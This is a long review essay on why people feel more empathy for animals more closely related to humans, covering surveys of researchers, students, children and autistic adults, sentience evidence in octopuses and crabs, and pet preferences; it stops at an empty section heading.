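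The experts therefore ranked animals much as the public did, with cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) as the main exception. Zipple and colleagues defined consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, and 64 per cent of the researchers ascribed it to most cephalopods, compared with 61 per cent for most birds. Only two of the 100 researchers worked on cephalopods. Zipple and colleagues suspect that the others had absorbed popular accounts such as the film *My Octopus Teacher*, or had noticed that cephalopods now get more legal protection in research than other invertebrates do.

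The low figures for insects are for "most insects", a far more sweeping claim than "most primates" because there are so many more insect species. 67 per cent of the researchers ascribed emotions to at least some insects. The researchers were also less confident about the groups to which fewer of them ascribed emotions, and average confidence accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between groups in how widely they ascribed them. Very few were confident that any group lacked emotions. Zipple and colleagues conclude that scientists who aren't sure whether animals have emotions tend to assume that they don't. One respondent, who had denied consciousness to every non-human group, explained, "As far as we know. I'm a scientist, I don't guess."

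If that is right, worms and beetles rank at the bottom partly because nobody knows much about them. But the confident respondents' higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate. A researcher may feel confident because she already believes her animals have emotions, and the people who chose to answer a survey on the subject probably had a strong interest in it beforehand.

### Does belief in suffering produce concern?

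People may empathize less with distantly related species because they doubt that those species can suffer. Yakhlef and colleagues describe belief in animal minds as one of the strongest and most consistent predictors of attitudes to using animals. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), whose survey included a robot, found that people were more willing to grant moral rights to beings they thought could feel pleasure and pain.

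*Exploring Compassion towards Laboratory Animals* (2023) reports the same association among biomedical students based in the UK and China. Students with higher compassion scores were more likely to believe that rats and fruit flies have emotions and that rats are conscious. Overall, 86 per cent of the students were certain or fairly sure that they themselves were conscious, 73 per cent that other people were, 61 per cent that rats were and 32 per cent that fruit flies were. The share fell by 13 percentage points between oneself and other people, and by 12 between other people and rats, so some students were evidently answering a philosophical question about how certain one can be that others are conscious.

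All these results are correlations, and empathy could influence beliefs about animal minds rather than the reverse. Someone who feels little for rats has less reason to wonder whether they are conscious, and people sometimes play down the minds of animals they eat. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal cite a study in which third-year veterinary students had less empathy for animals than first-years and also believed less in animal sentience. They suggest that veterinary training teaches students to suppress their social response to animals. If so, this detachment would lower both empathy and belief in sentience, and the loss of belief need not cause the loss of empathy.

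People's concern for animals seems to depend on more than how closely related the animals are to us. Octopuses are as distantly related to us as flies are, but *How University Students Evaluate the Use of Laboratory Animals* (2026) found that 38 per cent of students were against letting scientists use octopuses in experiments meant to help with human illness, compared with 19 per cent for flies. Fewer students objected to using fish (31 per cent) or rats (29 per cent) than octopuses, and only slightly more objected to using monkeys (40 per cent).

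The conservationists also rated the octopus above the rat and the salmon for consciousness, so these objections match beliefs about minds better than they match divergence times. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is only suggestive. People have also long associated rats with laboratories and sewers, which may reduce objections in the rat's case, whatever people think of its mind.

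Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) tested cause more directly in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, by varying how people thought about the similarities between humans and animals. Moral concern rose when people compared animals to humans, but not when they compared humans to animals. However, the experiment changed perceived similarity, which could raise concern without changing what people believe about suffering.

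A direct test would change only people's beliefs about whether an animal can feel. For instance, researchers could give two groups opposite evidence about whether a little-known crab feels pain, then measure how much each group cares about the crab. None of the surveys described here did this. Beliefs about sentience plausibly explain part of the gradient, and the octopus example suggests that they can outweigh relatedness, but nobody has shown how much of the gradient they explain.

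### Bias or reasonable inference?

If people care less about fish because they doubt that fish feel much, that is a prejudice only if the doubt is unreasonable.

There is a good argument for being more confident that animals closely related to us have feelings. Each of us knows only our own feelings directly and has to infer everyone else's from behaviour and bodies. A chimpanzee that screams when injured has a nervous system much like ours, inherited from an ancestor we shared only a few million years ago, so the scream probably has similar causes. The inference is weaker for animals that share less of this inheritance, so a person who is surer about chimpanzees than about wasps may simply have more evidence about chimpanzees.

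Zipple and colleagues suspect that the researchers they surveyed were biased. Of these researchers, 81 per cent called closeness to humans "not at all necessary" for having emotions, but 68 per cent said that it had influenced their answers. For facial expressions, the figures were 91 and 51 per cent. These answers don't conflict, because relatedness can be evidence of emotion without being necessary for it, just as a cough can be evidence of a cold. The case for bias is stronger for domestication, which influenced a quarter of the researchers, because it is hard to see why tameness would be evidence of feeling.

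An animal's likeness to humans is also an unreliable guide to what it feels. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal cite an experiment in which 69 per cent of four-year-olds mistook an aggressive dog's bared teeth for a smile.

The argument from shared nerves also supports a gentler decline than the one people report. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal point out that the core brain network for social behaviour has stayed essentially the same from fish to mammals for some 500 million years. If basic feelings depend on old structures like these, people should attribute to fish much of the feeling they attribute to mammals. Scientists disagree about whether fish have such feelings. Brian Key's "Why fish do not feel pain" (*Animal Sentience*, 2016) drew replies from Victoria Braithwaite and Paula Droege, Donald Broom, Culum Brown and others. Key bases his case on parts of the human brain that fish lack, but his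 critics answer that a different brain may do the same job.

That reply matters even more for octopuses and crabs. Their ancestors split from ours more than 600 million years ago and their brains evolved separately, so anatomy alone can't settle whether they feel pain, and researchers also have to look at how the animals behave.

Robyn Crook (2021) injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each octopus and then kept the animal in a chamber it had previously preferred. The octopuses avoided that chamber afterwards. When she gave injured octopuses a local anaesthetic in another chamber, they came to prefer that chamber, while uninjured octopuses given the same drug did not. A reflex would explain an arm pulling away from acid, but not a lasting change in which chamber the octopus prefers.

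Elwood and Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a less preferred type of shell than a preferred one. They seem to have weighed the shock against the value of the shell, whereas a fixed reflex would not vary with the shell's quality.

Birch and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 300 such studies for the British government. They judged each group of animals by eight criteria, such as whether it has nerves that detect injury, whether it weighs harm against reward, and whether it seeks painkillers when hurt. They found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. The evidence was weaker for some other decapod crustaceans (the ten-legged group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps), largely because fewer people had studied them. Parliament later included cephalopods and decapods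 in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), signed by a large group of scientists and philosophers, states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects. It treats the evidence for birds as stronger than the evidence for reptiles, though both groups are equally distant from humans, so the signatories weren't judging by kinship alone.

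Crabs are now a better example of neglect than octopuses, at least among people who know animals well. Conservationists rank the octopus level with the wolf, and most behaviour researchers believe that it has emotions. (According to the conservationists' survey, they overestimate some of the octopus's abilities, but only one respondent worked with octopuses.) The survey of behaviour researchers put crabs under "other invertebrates", alongside worms and jellyfish, and only 21 per cent of respondents ascribed emotions to most of that group. Some respondents may have thought that crabs were an exception, but they could not say so because crabs had no category of their own.

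Treating doubt as a "no" is the least defensible part of the ranking. Andrews (2011), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, traces the habit to psychologists' experimental rule of assuming that an animal lacks an ability until the evidence shows otherwise. She points out that without evidence, the rule entitles scientists only to say that they don't know. Andrews considers "anthropodenial", the mistake of denying animals mental states they have, worse than the opposite mistake because it discourages the research that could correct it. By this reasoning, the respondent who refused to guess and answered that no animal is conscious was still guessing. People's ranking of mammals, fish and insects is a fair rough guide to how much evidence they have about each, but a low rank is a poor reason to conclude that an animal feels nothing.

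## Why resemblance to humans raises empathy

Miralles and colleagues think that someone who picks a gorilla over a tick after a few seconds is reacting mainly to what she can see in the photographs. She is unlikely to have weighed the evidence about their nervous systems in that time. Researchers have proposed several ways that a humanlike appearance could produce a feeling of understanding. More than one could operate at once, but they lead to different expectations about children, about animals people know well, and about people who find other humans hard to read.

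### From a shared trait to a feeling

Miralles and colleagues call their explanation the anthropomorphic stimuli hypothesis. Humans and other species share some visible traits inherited from common ancestors, such as a head with two eyes above a mouth, or hands with fingers. According to the hypothesis, seeing these traits in an animal triggers the mental processes people normally use with each other, so they feel that they understand the animal, whether or not they do. Close relatives of humans have more of these traits than distant ones, so they produce a stronger response.

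On this account, empathy evolved because it helped humans cooperate. Empathy toward animals is a side effect, much as a bird's urge to feed its young can lead it to feed another species' chick. Miralles and colleagues suggest that this side effect may also have been useful, since early humans who could sense a wild mammal's mood would have been better at hunting or avoiding it, but they say that little is known about this.

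Under the hypothesis, a trait only has to look human to raise empathy, because observers can't see ancestry. A cuttlefish's large, complex eyes evolved separately from ours, but if the hypothesis is right, they should raise empathy as eyes inherited from a shared ancestor would. Empathy would then decrease with evolutionary distance only because close relatives usually look more like us.

The survey by Miralles and colleagues prompted the hypothesis but can't confirm it, because they relied on divergence time and did not count humanlike traits in the photographs.

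In the perception-action model that Preston and de Waal (2002) proposed in *Empathy*, seeing another individual in some state activates the observer's own representation of that state, which then triggers bodily responses. For example, someone who sees a monkey clutching an injured hand uses the same mental representation as when her own hand hurts. She may tense up, and she understands the monkey's pain partly by feeling a faint version of it. According to Vanutelli and Balconi (2015), in *Empathy and Prosocial Behaviours*, this activation is automatic and unconscious, and it happens more easily when the two individuals are similar and socially close. A torn fin has no obvious counterpart in a human body, so seeing an injured fish activates the observer's own representation of pain less easily.

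Experiments with human faces give the model some support. *Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children's empathy towards other species* (Dollion, Miralles and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which people spontaneously copied facial expressions more when the faces resembled their own. Vanutelli and Balconi describe another in which magnetic stimulation temporarily suppressed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The participants became worse at recognising facial expressions and mimicked them less. Recognition and mimicry therefore seem to depend on some of the same brain tissue, although this doesn't show that people recognise an expression by mimicking it.

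*Similarity versus familiarity* (2003), a commentary on Preston and de Waal's model, objects that they conflate similarity with familiarity. A dog looks much less like its owner than an unfamiliar chimpanzee does, but the owner has spent years learning what the dog's movements mean. If empathy comes from familiarity, resemblance may matter less than it seems to. Vanutelli and Balconi report that people catch yawns most readily from relatives, then from friends, then from acquaintances, and least from strangers. Relatives also look alike, but friends generally don't look much more like us than strangers do, so the difference between friends and strangers suggests that familiarity matters.

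The photograph survey is a weak test of the perception-action model because Miralles and colleagues chose the pictures to show different individuals of each species, not particular emotions. A participant looking at a resting iguana may have seen no emotion to mirror, and may have had to guess how well she would understand an iguana's emotions.

### Faces, voices and movement

An animal can share many traits with humans and still show little of how it feels. Some researchers therefore give more weight to the signals an animal sends than to its overall build. Antonio Ragusa develops this idea at length in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, a narrative synthesis that builds an argument from earlier work and reports no new data.

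Ragusa points out that mammals have facial muscles inherited from the same ancestors as ours, so people can follow the movements of their eyes and mouths. Most fish and reptiles lack mobile facial muscles. Insects signal with their antennae, with chemicals or with polarised light, which humans can't see. A frightened lizard may therefore do nothing that a human would recognise as fear. The observer doesn't feel she understands the lizard because the signals she relies on are missing, and on Ragusa's account she cares less about it for that reason.

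One possible explanation for this empathy comes from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects its errors. People learn what to expect of living things' movements and expressions largely from other people. A running dog fits these expectations fairly well, so an observer can quickly and confidently infer what it is doing and how it feels. A snake doesn't fit them, because it moves without limbs and has an almost immobile face, so the observer remains unsure.

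This idea is plausible but hard to test, because someone can claim that almost any unpopular animal violates expectations. It becomes more useful if researchers measure the mismatch before asking people how they feel. Ragusa mentions computer models that reproduce people's ratings of sentience from features such as facial mobility and how limbs bend, but gives no figures for their accuracy.

Calls let researchers study an animal's signals separately from its appearance, because listeners don't need to see the animal. Dollion and colleagues cite several such studies. Pongrácz and colleagues (2005) found that people can sort recordings of dog barks by the situation in which the dog was barking. Other studies tested how people interpret cats' calls and how well children and adults recognise emotions in macaques' calls. Tallet and colleagues (2010) found that experience with pigs affected how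 people perceived piglets' calls.

People can evidently tell something about a mammal's state from its voice alone. But these listeners heard only mammals, mostly domestic ones, so the results don't show whether accuracy falls with evolutionary distance. If people could hear agitation in a frog's call as easily as in a dog's bark, voices would explain little of why people empathize less with more distantly related species. The piglet study suggests that some of the skill comes from practice.

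### Practice, picture books and television

One explanation is that people feel less empathy for animals distantly related to us because they have had fewer chances to learn about them. A child who lives with a dog learns what usually follows a growl or a wagging tail. She can see from the dog's reactions whether she has read it correctly, and with practice she becomes quicker and surer. She gets far less practice with newts, while her picture books give bears and rabbits human voices and worries. On this view, resemblance matters mainly because it determines which animals people choose to live with and write about.

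Ragusa gives learning a large role. He writes that children who grow up with reptiles, or in places where people welcome insects, often show a weaker gradient. He also reports that a single short lesson on what reptiles, fish and invertebrates do for their ecosystems can make people more willing to protect them. But people can want to protect an animal without empathizing with it. For example, a person can support conserving earthworms for the sake of the soil without any idea of what an earthworm feels.

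The effects of exposure and relatedness are hard to separate. As Ragusa notes, city dwellers meet dogs every day and amphibians almost never, so both explanations predict more empathy for dogs. But in the adult ranking, orangutans and gorillas scored highest of the non-human animals, and hardly any Europeans have spent time with either, so direct contact can't explain their scores. Films and zoo visits might, but people also often see sharks on television, and that doesn't seem to produce similar empathy for them.

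### Animals at the same distance from us

If evolutionary distance itself determined empathy, species equally distant from humans would have the same empathy score. The eight protostomes in the 2019 survey, including a cuttlefish, a scallop, a spider and a tick, can test this because they are all equally distant from humans.

Scallops, sea urchins and sea squirts all scored as low as jellyfish, fungi and plants, which are more distantly related to humans. Sea urchins and sea squirts scored no higher than scallops, even though they are more closely related to us. Relatedness can't explain this pattern, but the difficulty of telling what these organisms feel from their bodies could.

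The tick's empathy score was close to those of the other protostomes, but its compassion score was far lower. Participants apparently found the tick about as hard to understand as the others, but were much less willing to save it. Resemblance may therefore explain how well people feel they understand an animal, but not how much they want to help it.

*Human attitudes towards animals in relation to species similarity to humans* (Batt, 2009) reports ratings for many more animals at matching distances. Batt showed 71 students at the University of Chester grey drawings of 40 wild species for six seconds each. The students marked how much they liked each species on a ten-centimetre line from strong dislike to strong liking. The average ratings, grouped by divergence time, fall in the following ranges.

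| Animals equally distant from humans | Least liked | Most liked |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, spiders, worms, molluscs and crustaceans | Housefly (2.1) | Moth (6.9) |
| Birds and reptiles | Python (3.2) | Owl (7.7) |
| Eels, trout and other ray-finned fishes | Eel (2.7) | Trout (5.5) |
| Bats, whales, hoofed mammals and carnivores | Bat (4.4) | Leopard (7.7) |
| Elephants and elephant shrews | Elephant shrew (3.6) | Elephant (7.8) |

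The averages for the 40 species ran from 1.9 for the jellyfish to 8.2 for the chimpanzee. The moth and the housefly are equally distantly related to us, but their averages are 4.8 points apart, about three quarters of the full range. Elephant shrews, which are small insect-eating mammals, are on the same branch of the family tree as elephants, but the students liked them far less.

These gaps show that evolutionary distance is not the only influence, but resemblance doesn't obviously explain them either, since a moth is no more like a human than a housefly is. Batt suggests that attractiveness may outweigh similarity among invertebrates, because they are all so unlike us that small differences in likeness hardly matter.

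Liking an animal does not necessarily mean empathizing with it. Batt's students rated their liking for scallops at 5.8, the same as for badgers, and they liked starfish more than trout. But the 2019 participants put scallops and sea urchins, which are relatives of starfish, at the bottom for empathy. People can evidently find an animal's shell or shape pretty without thinking they understand how it feels.

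### Measuring resemblance and changing it

Earlier researchers had mostly asked people how similar an animal was to humans. The answers are hard to interpret, because someone who loves dogs may call them humanlike for that reason. Batt instead recorded dozens of facts about each species, including its weight, number and type of limbs, eye position, diet, how it moves, whether it lives in groups, how it mates, how long it lives and which parent cares for the young. She then used a statistical method to place humans and the 40 species in an imaginary space, with species that shared many traits close together. She measured each species' dissimilarity to humans by its distance from them in that space.

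Students tended to like a species more if it was closer to humans on this measure. The correlation was 0.54, so similarity accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in average liking. The moth and the starfish were more popular than their similarity predicted, while the python and the earthworm were less popular.

The weak point is the choice of traits. A researcher has to decide whether having two legs counts as much as having a long life, and a different list might produce a different ranking. A related analysis of the same facts grouped humans with the chimpanzee and the langur, but also with the python, the emu and the shark, though few people would call a python humanlike.

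The results also do not separate resemblance from relatedness. Replacing Batt's similarity measure with rounded divergence times gives a correlation of roughly 0.6 with liking, in the expected direction, so relatedness predicts her students' ratings about as well as measured similarity does. With only 40 species, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

Similarity can also repel people. Batt cites an experiment by Beatson and Halloran, who showed people a video of bonobos mating. Reminding the viewers how similar bonobos are to humans made their attitudes toward bonobos more negative. One explanation is that people dislike being reminded that they are animals too. If so, the effect of similarity depends partly on which traits humans and the animal share.

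In *Mangy mutt or furry friend?*, Butterfield, Hill and Lord (2012) kept the animal the same and changed only how humanlike it seemed. In their first experiment, 42 psychology students read 12 short stories about dogs and children in need of help, from a hungry dog to one in a rushing river. Some of the descriptions used humanlike language. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to help a dog averaged 5.54 with humanlike language and 5.11 without it. Willingness to help a child averaged about 6.2 either way, with no significant difference.

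In the second experiment, 57 students looked at photographs of three dogs. Half rated the dogs on humanlike qualities, such as being a good listener or having a sense of humour, and the others on more doglike ones, such as having a good sense of smell or listening to commands. Those who rated humanlike qualities were more willing to adopt the dogs, or to give time or money to help them find homes (6.08 against 5.51). They also agreed more with statements in favour of animal rights and against eating meat.

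These experiments come closer to showing cause than any correlation across species. A dog's evolutionary distance from humans is the same however the dog is described, so relatedness can't explain the difference in people's responses. The experiments also add to the evidence from Bastian and Loughnan's work, described above, that comparing animals with humans can raise concern for the animals.

But saying that a dog has a sense of humour praises it as well as making it seem human. Butterfield and colleagues acknowledge that students may have guessed that the researchers thought well of the dogs described this way, and answered accordingly. An experiment with unpleasant human qualities, such as spite or vanity, would help to separate the effect of likeness from the effect of praise. Most of the students were women who had owned dogs. The researchers measured only how willing the students said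 they were to help, not whether they helped or felt empathy.

The researchers argue that thinking of dogs as humanlike made students more willing to help by improving their attitudes to animals in general. The order of the questions weakens this argument, because students said how willing they were to help the dogs before giving their views on animal rights. Offering to adopt a dog may well have made them more inclined to agree that animals have rights.

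### A weaker gradient in children

If people were born with a fixed response to humanlike traits, young children should show much the same gradient as adults. Dollion and colleagues individually tested 308 French children aged 5 to 12 at schools and community centres. They used 35 of the original 52 species, covering vertebrates and two sea squirts, and asked each child about 18 pairs of photographs. To explain what "understanding the feelings of an animal" meant, they first showed the children clips of dogs greeting their owners happily, avoiding them or ignoring them.

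The children also felt better able to understand species more closely related to humans. Their scores fell linearly, by about 7 points out of 100 for every 100 million years of divergence. Humans ranked first, at 0.76, whereas the adults had ranked the orangutan above humans.

The fitted effect of distance was 1.17 for the children and 2.54 for the adults in the 2019 survey. These numbers come from different sets of species, so we can't conclude from them that the effect is less than half as strong in children. (The paper on children also repeats the doubtful unit of one million years.) For a fairer comparison, Dollion and colleagues reanalyzed the adults' answers using only the pairs in which both species were among the 35. The effect was still clearly stronger in adults. The gap was largest for pairs that included a non-human primate and smallest for pairs of more distant vertebrates and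 sea squirts.

Among the children, the effect grew with age but did not vary detectably with sex, number of siblings, parents' education, living in the countryside or having animals at home. Two thirds of the children lived with animals, mostly cats and dogs. If everyday contact with mammals steepened the gradient, we would expect those children to differ from the rest, although children without pets still meet other people's dogs and read the same books.

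Dollion and colleagues interpret the age effect as a sign that experience and development shape the gradient. They take the perception-action model to predict the same gradient at every age, since a ten-year-old is no more similar to a gorilla than a five-year-old is. This draws too sharp a contrast, because Preston and de Waal's original account of the model included changes through experience, and listed past experience and explicit teaching among the effects it could explain. An older child may have richer representations of her own fear or pain to draw on, and so get more from an ape's expression.

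Dollion and colleagues also suggest that children come to specialize in reading humans. Pascalis and colleagues (2002) found that during their first year, infants get worse at telling monkeys' faces apart as they get better with human faces. Something similar may happen more slowly with emotions. As children learn to read people, they may become more sensitive to humanlike signals wherever they occur and less sensitive to other signals. This would strengthen the gradient even in a child who never met an animal.

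Another possible explanation is that younger children answer less consistently, which would make their gradient look weaker than it is. Dollion and colleagues removed 30 children who failed the same lenient check on repeated answers that the adults took. Random answering would flatten the steepest part of the gradient most, so it could also explain why the gap between children and adults is especially large for primates. The procedure may have contributed too, because an experimenter named both species for the children, while the adults saw photographs without names.

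The results suggest that the gradient isn't complete at birth. They don't show that people learn it from scratch, because a trait can develop with age without being learned, as adult teeth do. A gradient at the age of five isn't necessarily inborn either, since a five-year-old has already heard many stories about bears and few about salamanders. Studies of infants would provide better evidence, as would studies of children in societies where people live with very different animals. The existing evidence best fits an early tendency that grows stronger with development, experience or both.

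### When humans are harder to read than foxes

*Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings mostly differs for humans* (Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond, 2022) compares the answers of 202 autistic adults with those of the 1,134 adults who answered the same empathy question in 2019. The autistic adults saw the original photographs.

The two groups' average scores put the 24 non-human clades in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The gradient was somewhat weaker among the autistic adults, with a fitted effect of 1.59, compared with 2.54 in the other group.

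Humans were the main exception, scoring 0.53 among the autistic adults and 0.87 in the comparison group. Among the autistic adults, humans ranked 22nd of the 52 species, well below the average bird (0.65) and close to reptiles (0.57) and amphibians (0.51). The fox ranked first, with 0.84. When a pair showed a human and another mammal, about 72 per cent of the autistic adults felt better able to understand the other mammal, while 76 per cent of the comparison group chose the human.

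Not every group of observers empathizes most with humans, even though nothing resembles a human more than another human. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that likeness produces empathy, in which each additional humanlike trait always raises it.

Miralles and colleagues argue that a modified version of the idea still holds. They suggest that the more humanlike an animal is, the more people process it as they would a person. For most people, this makes the animal easier to understand. For an autistic person who finds people hard to read, it may bring some of the same difficulty. The groups should then differ most for humans, less for apes and least for distant species. The results broadly fit this prediction. The difference between the groups in the effect of distance was 2.5 for pairs with a human, 1.3 for pairs with another primate, 1.1 for pairs with another mammal, and about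 0.5 for more distant species.

The weaker gradient also fits Dollion and colleagues' idea about specialists in humans. If the gradient becomes steeper as people gain expertise with human signals, it should be flatter in adults who have gained less of it. The researchers compared the children with the autistic adults on the same 35 species and found no significant difference in the overall effect of distance. Only the results for humans differed. But the autistic adults contributed fewer than 1,900 choices to that comparison, so it doesn't prove that the groups are the same.

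The question measured only how well people felt they understood others. Miralles and colleagues suggest that autistic people may have learned from experience that their guesses about people can be wrong, and become cautious about making them. Autistic people's low score for humans could therefore reflect better knowledge of their own mistakes rather than a poorer understanding of people.

Another possibility is that the photographs caused discomfort, since some autistic people find eye contact unpleasant or even painful. A few participants may have chosen the animal because they preferred it, regardless of the question. The survey also included photographs of only four people, all strangers, and no questions about how well the participants understood friends, relatives or other autistic people.

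The sample limits how widely the result applies. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and about two thirds said they had Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without a delay in language or intellectual development. Only 171 pairs in the autistic group included a human, which is enough to establish a difference this large but too few to show which animals the participants found easier to understand than people.

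Perceived similarity still predicts empathy for most observers and most species, and the dog experiments suggest that it can cause empathy. Its effect seems to depend on what an observer has learned to expect from humanlike signals through her experience with people. Someone who has usually read people well, or believes she has, will feel comfortable with an ape's face, while the same face may make another person less sure of herself.

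## Pets, charismatic species and disliked animals

Dogs, pigs and cows belong to a single clade of mammals that excludes humans, so they are equally distant from us. Rats split from our lineage later, so they are slightly closer. BioNumbers' *Estimated time range of diversification of human and cow* lists 71.2 to 113 million years ago for the split from cows. For mice, which are as distant from us as rats, BioNumbers' *Estimated time range of diversification of human and mouse* lists 61.7 to 100.5 million. The ranges overlap because the dates are uncertain, but the order of the two splits is much more certain.

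People care more about dogs than pigs, and evolutionary distance can't explain any of that difference because the two species are equally distant from humans. If concern depended on distance alone, people would care just as much about cows, and a little more about rats. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which adults imagined that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. When the boats held one person and one dog, 85 per cent saved the person. With a pig in place of the dog, 93 per cent saved the person and only 3 per cent saved the pig.

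Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, call the tendency to put dogs ahead of other animals "pet speciesism". In their experiments, which involved 3,288 people in total, the tendency was stronger among people asked to think emotionally than among those asked to deliberate. The preference therefore seems to come more from feeling than from a considered view that dogs matter more than pigs.

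American law ranks these animals similarly. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers dogs in laboratories but not rats and mice bred for research. Sympathy only partly explains this difference, since laboratories use far more rodents than dogs and would have to pay for any extra protection. The Act also covers a pig in a medical laboratory but not one raised for food. The two pigs are the same species, so legislators were evidently responding to what people use the animal for.

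### Pets against people

Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine that their pet had run in front of a bus just as a foreign tourist stepped into the road, and that they had time to save only one. The researchers repeated the question with five other people in place of the tourist, then asked all six versions again with someone else's pet. The table gives the percentage who would save the animal.

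| Person in danger | Own pet, women | Own pet, men | Someone else's pet, women | Someone else's pet, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 44.9 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Hometown stranger | 41.9 | 27.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Distant cousin | 27.3 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Best friend | 11.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Grandparent | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Sibling | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Overall, 40.2 per cent would save their own pet over the tourist, but only 12.6 per cent would save someone else's. The question never named a species, so the two pets could easily be the same kind of animal. What changed was whose pet it was. The choices also depended heavily on the person in danger, although every person is at the same evolutionary distance, zero. Very few people would let a sibling or grandparent die for a pet. (The paper puts that share at about 2 per cent, but its own breakdown by sex implies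 3 or 4.)

Of the participants, 368 explained their choices. Among those who saved their pet over the tourist, about 60 per cent mentioned love for their pet or for animals. Another 27 per cent blamed the situation or the tourist, who they said should have been smart enough to get out of the way. Fewer than 2 per cent said that an animal's life was as important as a human's. Most of these people apparently saved the pet because it was a member of their household, not because of any view about the worth of other species.

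The 40 per cent figure is probably too high for the general public. The researchers recruited partly through a website for pet owners and told people the study was about moral reasoning and pets. Two thirds of the participants were women, and 92 per cent had owned a pet. The contrast between one's own pet and someone else's is more reliable because the same people answered both versions. The study did not test whether participants would really leave a tourist in front of a bus.

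Topolski and colleagues contrast their result with a 1993 study in which people were much more likely to save a human than an endangered gorilla or a dog that wasn't their own. Gorillas are far more closely related to us than pet dogs or cats are, so attachment may matter more than kinship in such choices, though the two studies used different dilemmas.

Other researchers have asked how people feel about a victim instead of whom they would save. Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017), in *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, gave 256 undergraduates a made-up news report about a brutal beating. According to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, each student read one of four versions, in which the victim was a one-year-old infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. The students then rated how sympathetic, softhearted, warm, compassionate,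 tender and moved they felt. These words describe something closer to compassion, though the researchers call it empathy.

The infant received the highest ratings and the adult human the lowest. Only the infant was rated significantly higher than the grown dog. Age therefore affected the ratings for human victims but not for dogs. Live Science's *Abused Puppies Get More Sympathy Than Adult Crime Victims* reports Levin's explanation that people see a grown dog as a larger puppy.

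Faunalytics' *Empathy For Humans And Empathy For Animals Compared* summarises three similar experiments by Angantyr, Eklund and Hansen (2011). In the first, women had more empathy for an animal than for a human, while men tended to have more for the human. In the other two, people had as much empathy for a puppy as for a child or a baby. The researchers suggest that animals attract empathy partly because people don't hold them responsible for the trouble they are in.

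In another experiment, 123 university students, 104 of them women, read about identical abuse of an infant and of a puppy. Overall, the infant's case bothered them more. The puppy's case bothered the students most attached to a pet more than it bothered any other group.

Helplessness explains these results better than species does. An adult human scored below a dog, even though other humans are our closest relatives. Readers may have assumed that a 30-year-old could defend himself or had provoked the attack. Topolski and colleagues describe a study by Cohen (2002) in which 16 people recruited at a veterinary clinic in New York said whom they would rescue first from a capsized boat. Seven chose their pet and five chose their partner. Ten explained that they would save whoever was least able to save himself.

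In Levin's experiment, each student read about only one victim and never had to choose between two, so the equal ratings don't show that people value a puppy's life as much as a baby's. A student who was as upset about the puppy as another was about the baby could still choose to save the baby if only one could be saved.

### Infant features and redirected care

In 1943, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described a set of features that babies share with many young animals, such as a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks. He called it the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, and thought it prompted adults to care for the young. Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested part of this idea by altering photographs of babies' faces. When they exaggerated the infant features, students found the babies cuter and felt more inclined to look after them.

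Bradshaw and Paul (2010), in *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation in the evolution of Homo sapiens?*, consider whether people redirect this parental care to other species. People in many different cultures, including hunter-gatherer ones, nurture young animals, so the habit may be a general human trait and not just a product of modern wealth. Some researchers compare a cute animal to a cuckoo chick that another species of bird feeds. On this view, caring for a puppy would be an evolutionary mistake, though perhaps a harmless one.

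Bradshaw and Paul think the parental response may not be the full explanation. They cite evidence that women of childbearing age respond most strongly to the features of human infants, and may find cute animals less attractive as a result. If so, the parental response is more selective than the comparison with cuckoos implies. They suggest that a girl who looked after young animals well may have shown others that she would make a good mother. Like Miralles and colleagues, they think empathy may have helped people to hunt animals, and they suggest it may also have helped with herding and domestication.

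These proposals are hard to test. All of them fit the fact that many cultures keep young animals, but so would a simpler explanation, that people enjoy animals and learn from their parents to keep them. There is better evidence that people respond to puppies because of their infant features than for any particular account of how that response evolved.

Breeding may have extended the appeal of puppies to adult dogs. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) dissected the heads of dogs and wolves and found that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which is slight or absent in wolves. The movement makes the eyes look larger. Waller and colleagues (2013) had already found that shelter dogs that made this movement more often were adopted sooner. They observed only 27 dogs, and the dogs that raised their eyebrows most may have been friendlier in other ways too. Dogs and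 wolves are equally distant from humans in evolutionary terms, so evolutionary distance can't explain any extra appeal that the muscle gives dogs.

Domestication alone doesn't explain why people favour dogs, because pigs and cattle are domestic too. Farmers bred them mainly for meat, milk and labour, whereas many dogs had to be easy to live with. Infant features don't reliably protect an animal either, since people eat piglets and calves. Piazza, McLatchie and Olesen (2018) found that pictures of baby animals made meat somewhat less appetising, mainly to women, but this brief effect offers far less protection than dogs have.

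### Familiar animals and related animals

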